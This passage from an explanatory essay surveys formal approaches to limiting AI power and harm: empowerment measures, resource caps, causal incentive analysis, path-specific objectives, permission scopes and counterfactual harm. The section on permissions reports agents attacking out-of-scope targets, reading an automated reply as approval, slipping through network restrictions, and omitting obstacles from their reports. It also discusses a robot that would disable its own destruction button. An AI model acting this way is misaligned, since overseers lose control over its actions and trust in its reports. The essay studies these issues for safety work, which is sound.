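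Designers could fix the garden by always giving the gate, the pond and the tree the same score, which brings the landing back to 0.75, but they would then be deciding that no goal worth counting distinguishes between the three. Turner and colleagues also point out that a distribution that rewards only being shut down gives the shutdown state the most POWER. Their theorems count reassignments instead of relying on one distribution, but the number of reassignments depends on the list of states.

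### Influence measured in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure in 2005 that doesn't mention goals at all. They called it empowerment. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions *A* and what its sensors register later, *S′*:

*empowerment = max I(A; S′)*.

The mutual information *I(A; S′)* is the number of bits that the later reading reveals about the action, and the maximum is over all the probability distributions the agent could use to choose its actions. Empowerment measures the influence an agent could have, whether or not the agent uses it. It is zero if nothing the agent does makes a difference. As *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains, it is log₂ *N* bits if the agent perfectly controls which of *N* distinguishable results occurs.

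The robot on the landing has log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of empowerment when the garden counts as one place, and log₂ 5, or about 2.32, when it counts as three. The measure therefore still depends on the ontology, even though it leaves out goals. Someone also has to choose how far ahead to look. Turner and colleagues give an example in which empowerment has one value when the number of steps is odd and another when it is even.

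Because empowerment is measured through a system's sensors, it also leaves out effects the system can't sense. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) describes a robot that can push a box but can't sense where the box is, so pushing it adds nothing to the robot's empowerment. By the same reasoning, a system that spreads rumors and never reads the replies has very little empowerment, so it could stay under a cap by ignoring the consequences of what it does. Designers can avoid this by using the state of the world instead of the sensor readings, but then they need a list of states again.

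### Caps that a program can check

A much simpler approach is to cap particular resources.

| Cap | What a program checks | A harmful act it permits | A harmless act it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend at most $100 | Payments | Talking Alice into giving away her savings | Paying $120 for a boiler repair she needs |
| Use at most ten hours of computing time | Usage logs | Writing a blackmail letter in one minute | Finishing a long weather calculation |
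| Open no new accounts | Account records | Persuading a neighbor to open one | Registering Alice for a library card |
| Use no network | Network traffic | Telling Alice she has a disease she doesn't have | Looking up a train time |

Dollars and accounts are human inventions, so these caps use human concepts. But a program can apply them reliably without knowing what anybody wants, so they aren't value-laden in Yudkowsky's sense. Designers make the value judgments beforehand, when they choose what to cap and set the numbers. A ban on self-replication is a similar limit.

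The harmful acts in the table work through information, helpers or persuasion. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's definition counts all of these as resources, because each makes new actions available, but none would show up in a system's financial accounts. Skill also changes how much a system can do with a capped resource. A system can do more with a hundred dollars if it knows whom to pay and what to write to them.

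Designers could also cap how many people a system may contact or how much it may tell them. But a system that can't tell anyone anything can't give advice, and a cap on message length applies equally to a true diagnosis and a false one. Caps are still useful because they limit the damage from many unforeseen failures. They work best for systems whose jobs need few resources and little conversation.

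### The machine's gain and people's loss

Most people who worry about powerful machines fear that people will lose control over their own lives. This is different from the machine gaining power. A robot could gain power without taking anything from Alice by putting solar panels on its own shed, or leave her poorer without gaining anything by burning her savings. Turner and colleagues mention game experiments in which agents that minimized a human player's empowerment behaved like adversaries, while agents that maximized it were helpful. They add that nobody yet understands formally when an agent that seeks POWER disempowers others.

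Measuring people's losses may not require knowing their goals. Alexander Turner has argued that some events are bad for almost any goal. If a meteor is about to hit Alice's town, we can tell that she will be less able to get what she wants without knowing what that is. One could object that a person who thinks all outcomes are equally good loses nothing, and neither does someone whose only wish is to be hit by a meteor. Turner replies that such goals are contrived and would be very rare in any reasonable distribution of goals. He also expects natural events to affect either nearly all goals or very few, so people seldom need to set an exact cutoff.

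This argument is convincing for meteors but less so for smaller events. Closing a village's only bus route ruins many plans for people without cars and hardly affects anyone else. Even the meteor is bad only for those it affects, since a distant creature that cares only about its own planet would lose nothing. The argument doesn't require knowing Alice's particular goals, but someone still has to decide whose abilities to count and which distribution of goals is reasonable.

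Evan Hubinger, who posts on the forum LessWrong as evhub, describes impact as a change in which values control which resources. He is skeptical of impact measures as safeguards, because he thinks they would have to capture basically everything people care about. He would rather use the mathematics of AUP to check whether an AI's method of pursuing goals favors some goals over others. For a method *f* and a set of goals *Y*, he proposes

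*neutrality(f, Y) = stdev{V(f(y)) − V(no-op)}*,

where *stdev* is the standard deviation over all goals *y* in *Y*. Each difference is how much better off goal *y* is when the method serves it than when the AI does nothing. A low result means that the method is neutral.

Suppose Alice cares about money, health and friendship. If an assistant can add 5 points to whichever of these she asks for, the standard deviation across the three is 0. An assistant that can add 9 points to her money, 5 to her health and 1 to her friendships has the same average but a standard deviation of about 3.3. If she uses the second assistant for everything, her life will become more centered on money. This is a danger with systems that are better at easily measured goals.

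As a limit on harm, however, the formula would allow the worst cases, because a method that lowered every goal's score by 5 points would also have a standard deviation of 0. Turner pointed out that avoiding deactivation similarly counts as nearly neutral, since it helps almost every goal. Hubinger replied that he had mixed up two ideas, how resources are divided among the agents in the world and how well one AI can serve different goals. The measure also requires a set *Y* that contains the values people care about, and he lists removing that requirement as future work.

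### Giving people more power

Several researchers have tried to build a measure of people's power into the machine's objective. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a way to train writing and coding assistants without inferring the person's goal. The assistant should write what is predictable and leave the real choices to the person. To make training examples, the method uses a language model to estimate how likely each continuation of a human text is, then keeps the longest one whose combined probability stays above a threshold. If the next four words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.75 and 0.6, the combined probability after each word is 0.9, 0.72, 0.54 and 0.32. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant learns to write three words and stop.

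This method doesn't require knowing what Alice wants her program to do, but it requires a model of what people tend to write. The assistant may still fill in predictable text that would be bad for her, such as a harmful clause that appears in most contracts in her trade.

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove that an assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of influence, may prefer controls that serve none of her goals. For example, it would prefer a panel that switches eight decorative lights on and off, which gives her 256 combinations, or 8 bits, to two buttons that reliably open the front door or call a doctor, which give her 1 bit.

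They also show that it isn't enough for Alice's actions to reveal her goal. Suppose someone rewires the two buttons so that she gets a doctor when she wants the door open, and the door opens when she wants a doctor. An observer who knows about the rewiring can still tell exactly what she wanted, but she never gets it. In simulations that excluded both kinds of failure, the measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

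Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, therefore bring goals back in. Their robot doesn't guess which goal a person has. It estimates the probability *V(s, g)* that she would reach each possible goal *g* if she tried, and computes her power as

*W(s) = log₂ Σ V(s, g)²*.

Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to goals Alice can reach reliably. If she can choose between two certain outcomes, she has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, she has log₂ (4 × (½)²) = 0 bits.

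The robot's reward in each state is *−(Σ 2^(−W))^η*, where the sum is over people, *W* is each person's power in bits, and *η* is slightly above 1. Suppose Alice and her neighbor have 1 bit each, so the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If the robot takes away Alice's last choice, her term alone becomes 1, so the sum rises above 1 and the reward falls, however much power the robot gives her neighbor in exchange.

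Heitzig and Potham tested this in a small grid where a locked door stood between a person and a green square. The robot wasn't told that the person wanted to reach the square, and every open cell counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

This shows that a robot can help someone without learning what she wants, at least in a tiny world with one person. In a real building, the door may be locked because someone else wants privacy. Helping one person then reduces another's control. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) is named for this conflict. The robot would take the second person's loss into account only if its list of possible goals included keeping others out.

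Heitzig and Potham define goals as sets of states, partly because single-state goals cause problems when designers add detail to the model. If the garden is split into three places, "be somewhere in the garden" can still be one goal, but somebody has to decide that the three places belong together. Heitzig and Potham hope to get such goals from language models trained on human text. The robot also needs a model of human behavior, including habits, mistakes and social norms. Their approach avoids learning an individual's preferences, but it relies heavily on other facts about people.

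In a later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they derive similar formulas from axioms and work out how such a robot would behave. It would limit the number of choices it offers, because people make more mistakes with long menus. With the squared probabilities above, it would offer about six options to someone whose reliability *β* is 2 and about 19 if *β* is 3. If a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of the outcome by 1%, the robot would ask for confirmation once before obeying.

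Other predictions are less reassuring. The robot might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate. It would usually leave its pause button working but disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help if it were destroyed. If Alice owns the robot, destroying it harms nobody and is surely her decision, yet a measure of her power gives the robot a reason to stop her.

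Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the robot starts out ignorant of people's goals and gradually learns which are more likely. This would bring their approach closer to an assistance game. They also expect that a robot that increases human power may gain even more power itself, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. They think it is debatable whether this is a problem if people gain power too. It is a problem if the robot's measure of human power is wrong, because people would then have to correct a machine that had become more powerful than they are.

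## Can a system be kept within its task when its effects spread?

Designers could also avoid having to measure anyone's power by building a machine for one subject and confining it there. A machine that only proves theorems seems unlikely to take control of Alice's life. Keeping a system in its domain can mean limiting any of four things: the information it has, the actions it can take, what it has an incentive to influence, or what it actually affects. Russell's formal oracle, which only chooses the next correct step in a proof, shows how these limits differ.

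| What designers restrict | How they could do it for a theorem prover | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What it knows | Train it on mathematics alone | It may still pick up facts about people from how they write proofs |
| Which actions it has | Let it output only valid proof steps | A valid proof can still be dangerous |
| What it has a reason to influence | Reward it only when a program accepts the proof | They may overlook another way for it to affect its reward |
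| What it in fact affects | Let nobody see the proof | The prover becomes useless |

Suppose an engineer asks the prover whether thieves could quickly break a bank's encryption, and it proves that they could. The proof has effects along two paths:

*proof → program's verdict → reward*

*proof → what the engineer believes → what she does → everyone else*

She may warn the bank, or she may sell the proof to thieves. The upper path is the same in both cases, so the prover gets the same reward. Designers can't cut the lower path, because a proof that changes nobody's beliefs or actions is useless. They can narrow it by letting the prover answer only "proved" or "not proved", but even that answer could decide whether a city opens a bridge.

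### When a system has a reason to influence something

The prover affects the engineer but gains nothing by it, because its reward depends only on the program's verdict. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) makes this distinction precise using causal influence diagrams. Each diagram has one node for the agent's decision, at least one for its utility (the score it maximizes), and others for anything else relevant. An arrow means that one node directly affects another.

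Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if influencing that variable is a way to change the agent's score. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the score. The engineer's beliefs aren't on any such path. If the designers scored the prover by her ratings instead of the program's verdict, they would create a path through her beliefs, and the prover could raise its score by writing proofs that impressed her.

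Their example is a recommender that gets a reward for clicks, like the ones Russell criticizes. The posts it shows affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks, so the diagram allows an incentive to change her opinions. The designers can instead reward it for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from her original preferences. Changing her opinions then doesn't increase its reward, and the designers don't have to decide which opinions she should hold. The model must not include the effect of earlier posts on her, so the designers might train it to predict how many clicks each post would get if she saw it alone.

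The test uses only the arrows, so designers can apply it before they know any of the numbers. For the same reason, it can't measure how strong an incentive is, and a path shows only that an incentive is possible. Designers also have to draw the arrows correctly. The definition excludes side effects by design, so a recommender with no incentive to change Alice's opinions may change them anyway.

### Removing the incentive without scoring the outcome

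Sometimes designers can't change the reward so easily, because the variable they want to protect affects the task. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives the example of an agent that has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path earns 1 point because the ice cream melts before the agent arrives. The short path earns 10 points, but a person is standing on it beside a river, and the agent can get through by pushing the person into the water.

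The agent's plan affects its reward along two paths:

*plan → route taken → reward*

*plan → person's position → reward*

The formal definition of a control incentive compares two expected scores:

*E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]*.

Here *o* is what the agent observes before it decides, and *U* is its score under its best plan. *U(X_d)* is the score it would get if the variable *X* responded as though the agent had made some other decision *d*, while everything else responded to the best plan. The incentive exists if the two scores differ under every best plan.

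The best plan here is to barge and then take the short path, which scores 10 points. If the person were instead where they would be had the agent chosen the long path, they would still be in the way and the same plan would score 0. The agent therefore has an incentive to control where the person is.

A path-specific objective removes that incentive by ignoring one of the paths when it scores a plan. Write *Z* for the variable that designers want to protect, *a* for the plan under consideration and *ā* for a default plan. An ordinary agent maximizes *E[U(a, Z(a))]*, with *Z* responding to its plan. The path-specific agent maximizes

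*E[U(a, Z(ā))]*,

where *Z* takes the value it would have had under the default. If the default leaves the person on the path, the scores are:

| Plan | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Try the short way without barging | 0 | 0 |
| Barge, then take the short way | 10 | 0 |

The path-specific agent takes the long path, and its designer didn't have to specify how bad it is to push someone into a river. A designer who used a penalty instead would have to set it above 9 points, because with a penalty of 5 the agent would net 5 points by barging but only 1 by going around.

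Unlike an impact measure, this does not penalize the agent when the person moves. The agent therefore has no reason to hold them in place, the kind of reason that the robot with the starting-state baseline had to take sushi off a conveyor belt. But the agent also has no reason to ask the person politely to step aside, because asking, like barging, works by changing the person's position, and the objective gives no credit for either.

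The agent also behaves oddly if it accidentally knocks the person into the river. It then takes the short way and gets its 10 points. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as desirable in many cases, since the agent is responding to a change it didn't seek. Most people would want it to pull the person out first, but its objective doesn't reward a rescue.

### Who decides which variables are delicate?

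Farquhar and colleagues call a variable delicate if it is both subtle (hard to write a reward for) and manipulable (deliberate influence on it can easily do harm). A person's political views are an example. They are subtle because there may be no ethical ranking of them, or because it may be wrong for a company to build one into a machine. An asset's market price may be subtle because the law forbids traders to move it deliberately.

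The easiest variable to choose is the part of the computer that stores the agent's reward function, because almost any designer, whatever their values, would want the agent to have no incentive to tamper with it. Most other choices depend much more on what people value. To test the method, Farquhar and colleagues simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. They treated users' preferences as delicate but not users' loyalty to the service, assuming that it is wrong to try to change people's tastes but fine to keep them coming back with good recommendations. Someone worried about compulsive use of social media might treat both as delicate.

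Designers can't avoid the choice by calling everything delicate, because the agent would then have no path from its actions to its reward, and so no reason to act. The method also works poorly when the task is to change a delicate variable. A tutor has to change what Alice believes about algebra. If its objective gives no credit for changes in her beliefs, the tutor has no reason to teach her, but if all changes earn credit, it may gain by convincing her that she understands something she doesn't. Designers could separate beliefs formed by evidence from beliefs formed by pressure, but then they would have to decide which ways of influencing people are legitimate.

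Designers also have to judge which default to use. In the simulation, they could hold people's preferences at their current values, assume that preferences drift by a simple rule, or work out how preferences would have developed under a trustworthy default policy. Farquhar and colleagues think the last option is the most principled. It requires predicting how people's preferences change, so a system with no incentive to influence Alice may still need a detailed model of her. Experiments can't generally identify these effects over more than one step, so designers need further assumptions or a simulator.

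All three versions slowed the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But preferences also drifted when the recommendations were completely random, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add stability as a third condition for safety. A delicate variable is stable if side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which comes apart if someone presses the right spots but survives use as a mallet. They hypothesize that political beliefs are fairly stable because people already withstand many influences, but they admit that stability is hard to prove. If the articles that interest a user most also radicalize him, a recommender can do serious damage even if it has no incentive to change his views.

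Path-specific objectives still require less from designers than a full account of human values would. Designers have to list the things a machine must not use as a means to its goal, but they don't have to specify what state those things should be in.

### Would a system that thinks only about physics be safer?

Designers might avoid more of these problems by restricting what the system knows. Scott Garrabrant, who had warned against human models in a 2019 post with Ramana Kumar, debated this with Rohin Shah in 2021. Garrabrant thought it moderately likely that a superhuman system would be significantly easier to make safe if it worked on something like physics and didn't model people. He saw a small but real chance that such systems alone could do enough to get humanity through the dangerous period.

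Since the post, his main reason had shifted to what overseers could detect inside a system. After twenty years of hard work, he thought, researchers might be able to tell a system that was thinking about physics from one that was thinking about people. He saw no hope of telling a system that modeled people honestly from one that modeled them to manipulate them. If that is right, a ban on all thinking about people would be much easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation alone.

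Shah was more optimistic about oversight, though he agreed that it gets harder when the behavior people want is close to manipulation. He argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, and much less on whether people give the feedback in training. A system that sells things has to model its customers however it is trained, while one that predicts how particles move needs to know very little about people. On this view, designers who want less human modeling should choose different tasks.

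Garrabrant objected that the kind of feedback matters too. If people train a physics system by checking only whether its predictions come true, the feedback contains little information about those people. If they also judge how it reasons, the system can learn what reasoning they approve of. Shah accepted this for physics. He guessed, using numbers he said he had made up, that judging the reasoning might give a physics system ten times as much information about people, but a sales or marketing system only about 1% more.

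Leaving out that feedback is also risky, because a system that developed its own way of reasoning might become impossible for people to follow. Garrabrant thought this risk and the risk of undetected manipulation were too different to compare directly, so he wanted researchers to study both approaches. Shah thought methods that learn from human reasoning were more than a hundred times as likely as the alternative to work as part of a complete plan. It was unclear how a physics system would make anyone safer. Garrabrant suggested that such a system might help invent reliable brain scanning, but he presented this as a possibility to investigate.

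Shah also thought that the advantage of a physics system would shrink as it became more capable. A system that was only somewhat smarter than people couldn't easily deceive them if it knew nothing about them. A vastly smarter one with goals of its own might want more resources, learn about people in order to get them, and do so quickly. In the terms of the causal diagrams, its designers would have missed a path:

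*plan → people → computers → answers → reward*.

People control the computers that the system needs, so the system could gain by influencing those people even though its task never mentions them. Garrabrant agreed that the restriction could only be temporary, since human values have to shape the future at some point.

Shah's claim about tasks seems right about the minimum knowledge a system needs, but in practice a system can have more. A language model that answers only physics questions has usually already learned about people from its training text. To exclude that knowledge, its designers would have to remove it or start again with different data.

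### What an agent has permission to do

Developers mostly restrict the actions of today's agents by giving them certain tools and accounts, with instructions about what they may do with them. An agent's authorized scope is the set of systems, data and actions that the person in charge has permitted for a task. A physical description of a computer doesn't include this scope, because it depends on what somebody agreed to. For example, if a client's permission ends at midnight on Friday, a security tester who sends the same commands to the same server on Friday and Saturday is within scope only on Friday.

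If someone writes down an agent's scope as a list of addresses and allowed commands, a program can check whether the agent stays within it without needing a model of humans. But the list has to come from a person with the authority to grant those permissions. Alice, for example, can't authorize an agent to read her neighbor's email.

Recent tests suggest that capable models don't reliably respect such limits when nothing physically stops them from crossing the line. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), it completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-6 Astra still did so occasionally after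 the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, so unclear wording can't explain every case.

GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Whether the reply gave permission depends on more than its wording. If Alice tells a plumber to use his best judgment about a leak, he can choose which pipe to replace, but he can't break into the flat upstairs. He knows this because he understands what she can authorize and what she was probably thinking about.

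The institute had switched off safeguards designed to block this activity, and the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. But agents have also crossed such limits outside simulations. The software developer Simon Willison quotes an earlier report in which the institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 runs of two of its security challenges. Some targeted real people and organizations. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no resulting harm. The institute was uncertain how far the model had recognized that the people were real.

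Around the same time, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says the model could continue a task without asking the user, and sometimes turned to outside tools or services when doing so might be unsafe. It had improved at finishing difficult work instead of stopping early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent in scope while letting it push through obstacles.

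The balance is hard because an agent can't always tell a limit it should respect from an obstacle it should work around. Suppose Alice asks it to summarize the files in a folder and one of them is locked. She may have forgotten to share that file, or she may not want anyone to read it. An agent trained to overcome difficulties has a reason to look for another copy, which would help Alice if she forgot to share the file but breach her privacy if she wanted it kept private.

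OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when it reported its work. Such omissions make it harder to check whether an agent stayed within its task. If the agent's summary doesn't mention the locked file, Alice has no reason to ask whether the agent got around the lock.

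### What access permissions can enforce

If access permissions have no gaps, they work regardless of what the agent knows or has a reason to do. But they enforce only the limits somebody has configured. Suppose Alice asks an agent to move her train journey from Friday to Saturday. Its permissions let it read her mailbox, spend up to $100 from her account and visit only the train company's website.

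| What the agent might do | Do its permissions allow it? | Did Alice ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read her ticket confirmation | Yes | Yes |
| Read a letter from her doctor in the same mailbox | Yes | No |
| Pay a $5 fee to change the ticket | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Pay $95 to move her to first class | Yes | Probably not |
| Check a news site for a rail strike on Saturday | No | Probably |

The permissions allow two things she doesn't want and prevent one that would help her. She could tighten them so that the agent sees only messages from the train company and can't read the doctor's letter. But someone has to work out beforehand what the task needs. If a language model does this by turning her request into a list of permissions, it is interpreting her intent. That is still safer than having the agent interpret it while working, because a separate program can enforce the list even if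 something later leads the agent to ignore it.

Designers can also require the agent to treat every refusal of access as final. The agent can follow this rule without knowing why Alice locked a file, and a program can often check whether the agent tried again by another route. The agent would leave some legitimate work undone, such as summarizing a file Alice forgot to share, but it could report the problem and let her decide.

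The rule doesn't help when a faulty setting lets the agent through. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a different OpenAI research model that was supposed to train without internet access. In September, it got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours.

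An agent can also have more access than people intended without doing anything to get it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that, in a later test at the institute, a configuration error started two models further inside a simulated company network than the researchers had intended. The models met no refusal that they could have obeyed, because the settings already gave them that access. To recognize the mistake, they would have had to work out what the researchers were trying to test.

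## Can harm be defined formally without a measure of human welfare?

An agent can stay within its permissions and still leave someone worse off, for example by spending $95 of Alice's money on a first-class seat she didn't want. Designers could add a general rule against causing harm, but only if they can define harm precisely enough for a program to check.

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) start from the counterfactual comparative account, which they consider the most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy. An act harms someone if they would have been better off without it, and benefits them if they would have been worse off without it. The robot that breaks Alice's vase harms her if she would have been better off had it gone around. "Better off" refers to welfare, so the account isn't neutral about values. Formal versions are still useful because they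 separate causal facts from judgments about what is good for people, so designers can see how many such judgments a machine would need.

### Two treatments that save the same number

Suppose half the patients with a certain disease survive without treatment, and doctors have two drugs to choose from.

| Out of 100 patients | No treatment | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have died, but the drug saves them | 0 | 30 | 50 |
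| Would have lived, but the drug kills them | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Alive at the end | 50 | 80 | 80 |

Suppose two treatments have the same survival rate, but only one of them ever kills a patient who would have lived. A doctor who looks only at survival rates has no reason to prefer the other. Richens and colleagues use a similar pair of treatments and say that doctors systematically favor the one that never kills such a patient.

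Their definition captures this difference. Let *a* be the action taken, *x* its context (such as the patient's medical history) and *y* the outcome. *U* is the person's utility, and *ā* is a default action used for comparison. The harm is

*h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y′ | a, x, y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y))*,

where the sum runs over every outcome *y′* that the default might have produced. Given what happened to this patient, the formula considers what would have happened under the default. Whenever the patient would have been better off, it counts the difference, weighted by its probability. A matching formula for benefit counts the cases in which the patient would have been worse off.

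Let survival have a utility of 1 and death 0, and let the default be no treatment. A patient whom B kills, and who would have lived, suffers a harm of 1. B's expected harm is therefore 0.2 and A's is 0. Their expected benefits are 0.5 and 0.3. (In the paper's own example, the harmful drug kills 20% of patients through an allergy, but half of those would have died of the disease anyway, so its expected harm is 0.1.)

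Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. Here the gain is 0.3 for both drugs. An agent that maximizes expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in exchange for an equal amount of extra benefit. To make the agent averse to harm, they have it maximize

*V = U − λh*

instead, where *λ* sets how much more weight harm gets. With *λ* = 1, A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.6.

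Aversion to harm differs from aversion to risk. In another of their examples, Alice invests $80 and expects a return of $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10 to her return. An assistant that penalizes variation in her return never makes the trade, however the designers weight the penalty. It resizes or cancels the investment instead, because its objective doesn't distinguish losses it causes from losses the market would have caused anyway. An assistant that penalizes harm makes the trade if *λ* is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20, which could turn a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. So the designers still have to decide how much harm a gain can justify.

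### What outcome statistics leave out

An engineer might try to get the same result more simply, by giving a death after B a worse score than a death after A. That works as long as B is the drug that kills people who would otherwise have lived. Suppose the disease changes, so that of every 100 patients, A now saves 50 and kills 20, while B saves 30 and kills none. The survival rate is still 80% with either drug. A score that depends only on the drug and the outcome doesn't change, so the system keeps prescribing A. Retraining it doesn't help, because the new survival data match the old.

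Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call an objective factual if it scores only the context, the action and the outcome, as standard machine learning objectives do, including reward models trained on human feedback. Suppose there are at least two alternatives to the default, and the person's utility depends on the outcome and not only on the agent's action. Then for every factual objective, there is some change in the environment after which the objective can lead an agent to do needless harm, where another action would have given at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. An agent that maximizes *V* with any positive *λ* never does needless harm.

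The theorem shows that such a change exists, not that it is likely. The two drugs also illustrate a difficulty with the proposed remedy. Survival data can't reveal that the drugs have switched roles, even to an agent that reasons about counterfactuals. The agent also needs a causal model that describes which patients would have lived without treatment. If the only known facts are that 80% survive with a drug and 50% without it, the drug's expected harm could be anything from 0 to 0.2, because anywhere from none to all of the 20% who die might have lived without it. A and B are the two extremes. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent knows the causal model, and they discuss how to find an upper limit on harm when it doesn't.

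They also applied their method to trial data on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a statistical model that predicts how much a daily dose reduces patients' symptoms and how much this varies between patients. Utility was the reduction in symptoms, and the default was no drug. The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 milligrams a day. With *λ* = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 milligrams. Lowering the dose could reduce expected harm by 90% while losing 2% of the treatment effect, and a smaller cut could halve expected harm while losing 0.2%.

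That is an impressive trade-off, but the harm figures depend on the model, because nobody can observe how a treated patient would have done without the drug. They also depend on what counts as utility. Only symptoms of the illness count here, so any other side effect adds no harm at any dose.

### Harm as causing a bad outcome

Sometimes an event plainly harms a person who would have been no better off without it. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive, so by the simple counterfactual account the heart attack did him no harm. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause acts before another can. The paper also gives a more realistic case, in which a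 military drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to destroy.

Their definition uses the idea of causing a bad outcome. An act *x* harms someone who ends up with outcome *o* if two conditions hold:

1. *u(o) < d*, where *u* is the person's utility and *d* is a default utility for the situation.
2. There is an alternative act *x′* such that doing *x* rather than *x′* caused *o* rather than some better outcome *o′*.

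"Caused" has a technical meaning here. To test whether *x* caused *o*, we replace *x* with *x′* and see whether the outcome changes, but we may hold some other facts as they actually were. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him and take away the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. If the default is that he is alive, both conditions hold and the heart attack harmed him.

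Richens and colleagues handle preemption by letting the modeler ignore some causal paths, such as the path by which the heart attack stopped the cannonball from being fatal. Beckers and colleagues object that this approach gives no principle for choosing the paths, so a modeler can tailor the result. Richens and colleagues reply that holding actual facts fixed when considering an alternative action wrongly blames people for harm. Suppose a soldier is drowning while two enemy sharpshooters watch. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter never fired, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the officer counts as having harmed him. That seems wrong, because the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

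### Where judgments about welfare enter

Both accounts leave the same kinds of decisions to the person who applies them.

| What the modeler has to supply | Richens and colleagues | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How good each outcome is for the person | Utility *U* | Utility *u* |
| The standard of comparison | A default action | A default utility |
| The alternatives | The default action only | Every act the model treats as possible |
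| What to set aside | Any causal paths the modeler excludes | Nothing, since the definition allows holding any fact fixed |

What counts as harm here depends on the utility function. If death had a utility of 1 and survival a utility of 0, while the trial results, the biology and the formula stayed the same, the 30 patients whom A saves would be the ones it harms. Its expected harm would be 0.3 and its expected benefit 0. B's expected harm would be 0.5, and the 20 patients it kills would count as its benefit. An agent averse to harm would then leave everybody untreated. Under the definition of Beckers and colleagues, too, a drug that kills a patient would do the patient no harm, because death would no longer have a lower utility than staying alive.

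Most patients would find those utilities absurd, but people disagree in less extreme cases. Beckers and colleagues mention a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain. The causal facts don't determine whether the doctor harmed the patient.

Deciding whether harm occurred requires less information about welfare than measuring the harm does. To decide this under Beckers and colleagues' definition, the modeler only has to rank the outcomes and place the default in that ranking. Calculating expected harm involves adding up differences in utility, so the modeler also has to decide how much worse death is than a broken arm.

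The modeler also decides whether utility stands for preferences or for welfare. Richens and colleagues use the person's own preferences. Beckers and colleagues usually do too, but they suggest that when a parent refuses to give a child ice cream, the parent's utility function may be the right one to use.

#### The default

The default matters most for distinguishing harm from failure to benefit. If Alice considers giving her neighbor a set of golf clubs and then keeps them, he is worse off than if she had given them to him, but few people would say she harmed him. Beckers and colleagues set the default at the neighbor's utility without the clubs, so the first condition fails. They apply the same reasoning to a customer who leaves no tip. The customer harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and the default is that they receive one, but not in European countries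 where nobody expects a tip.

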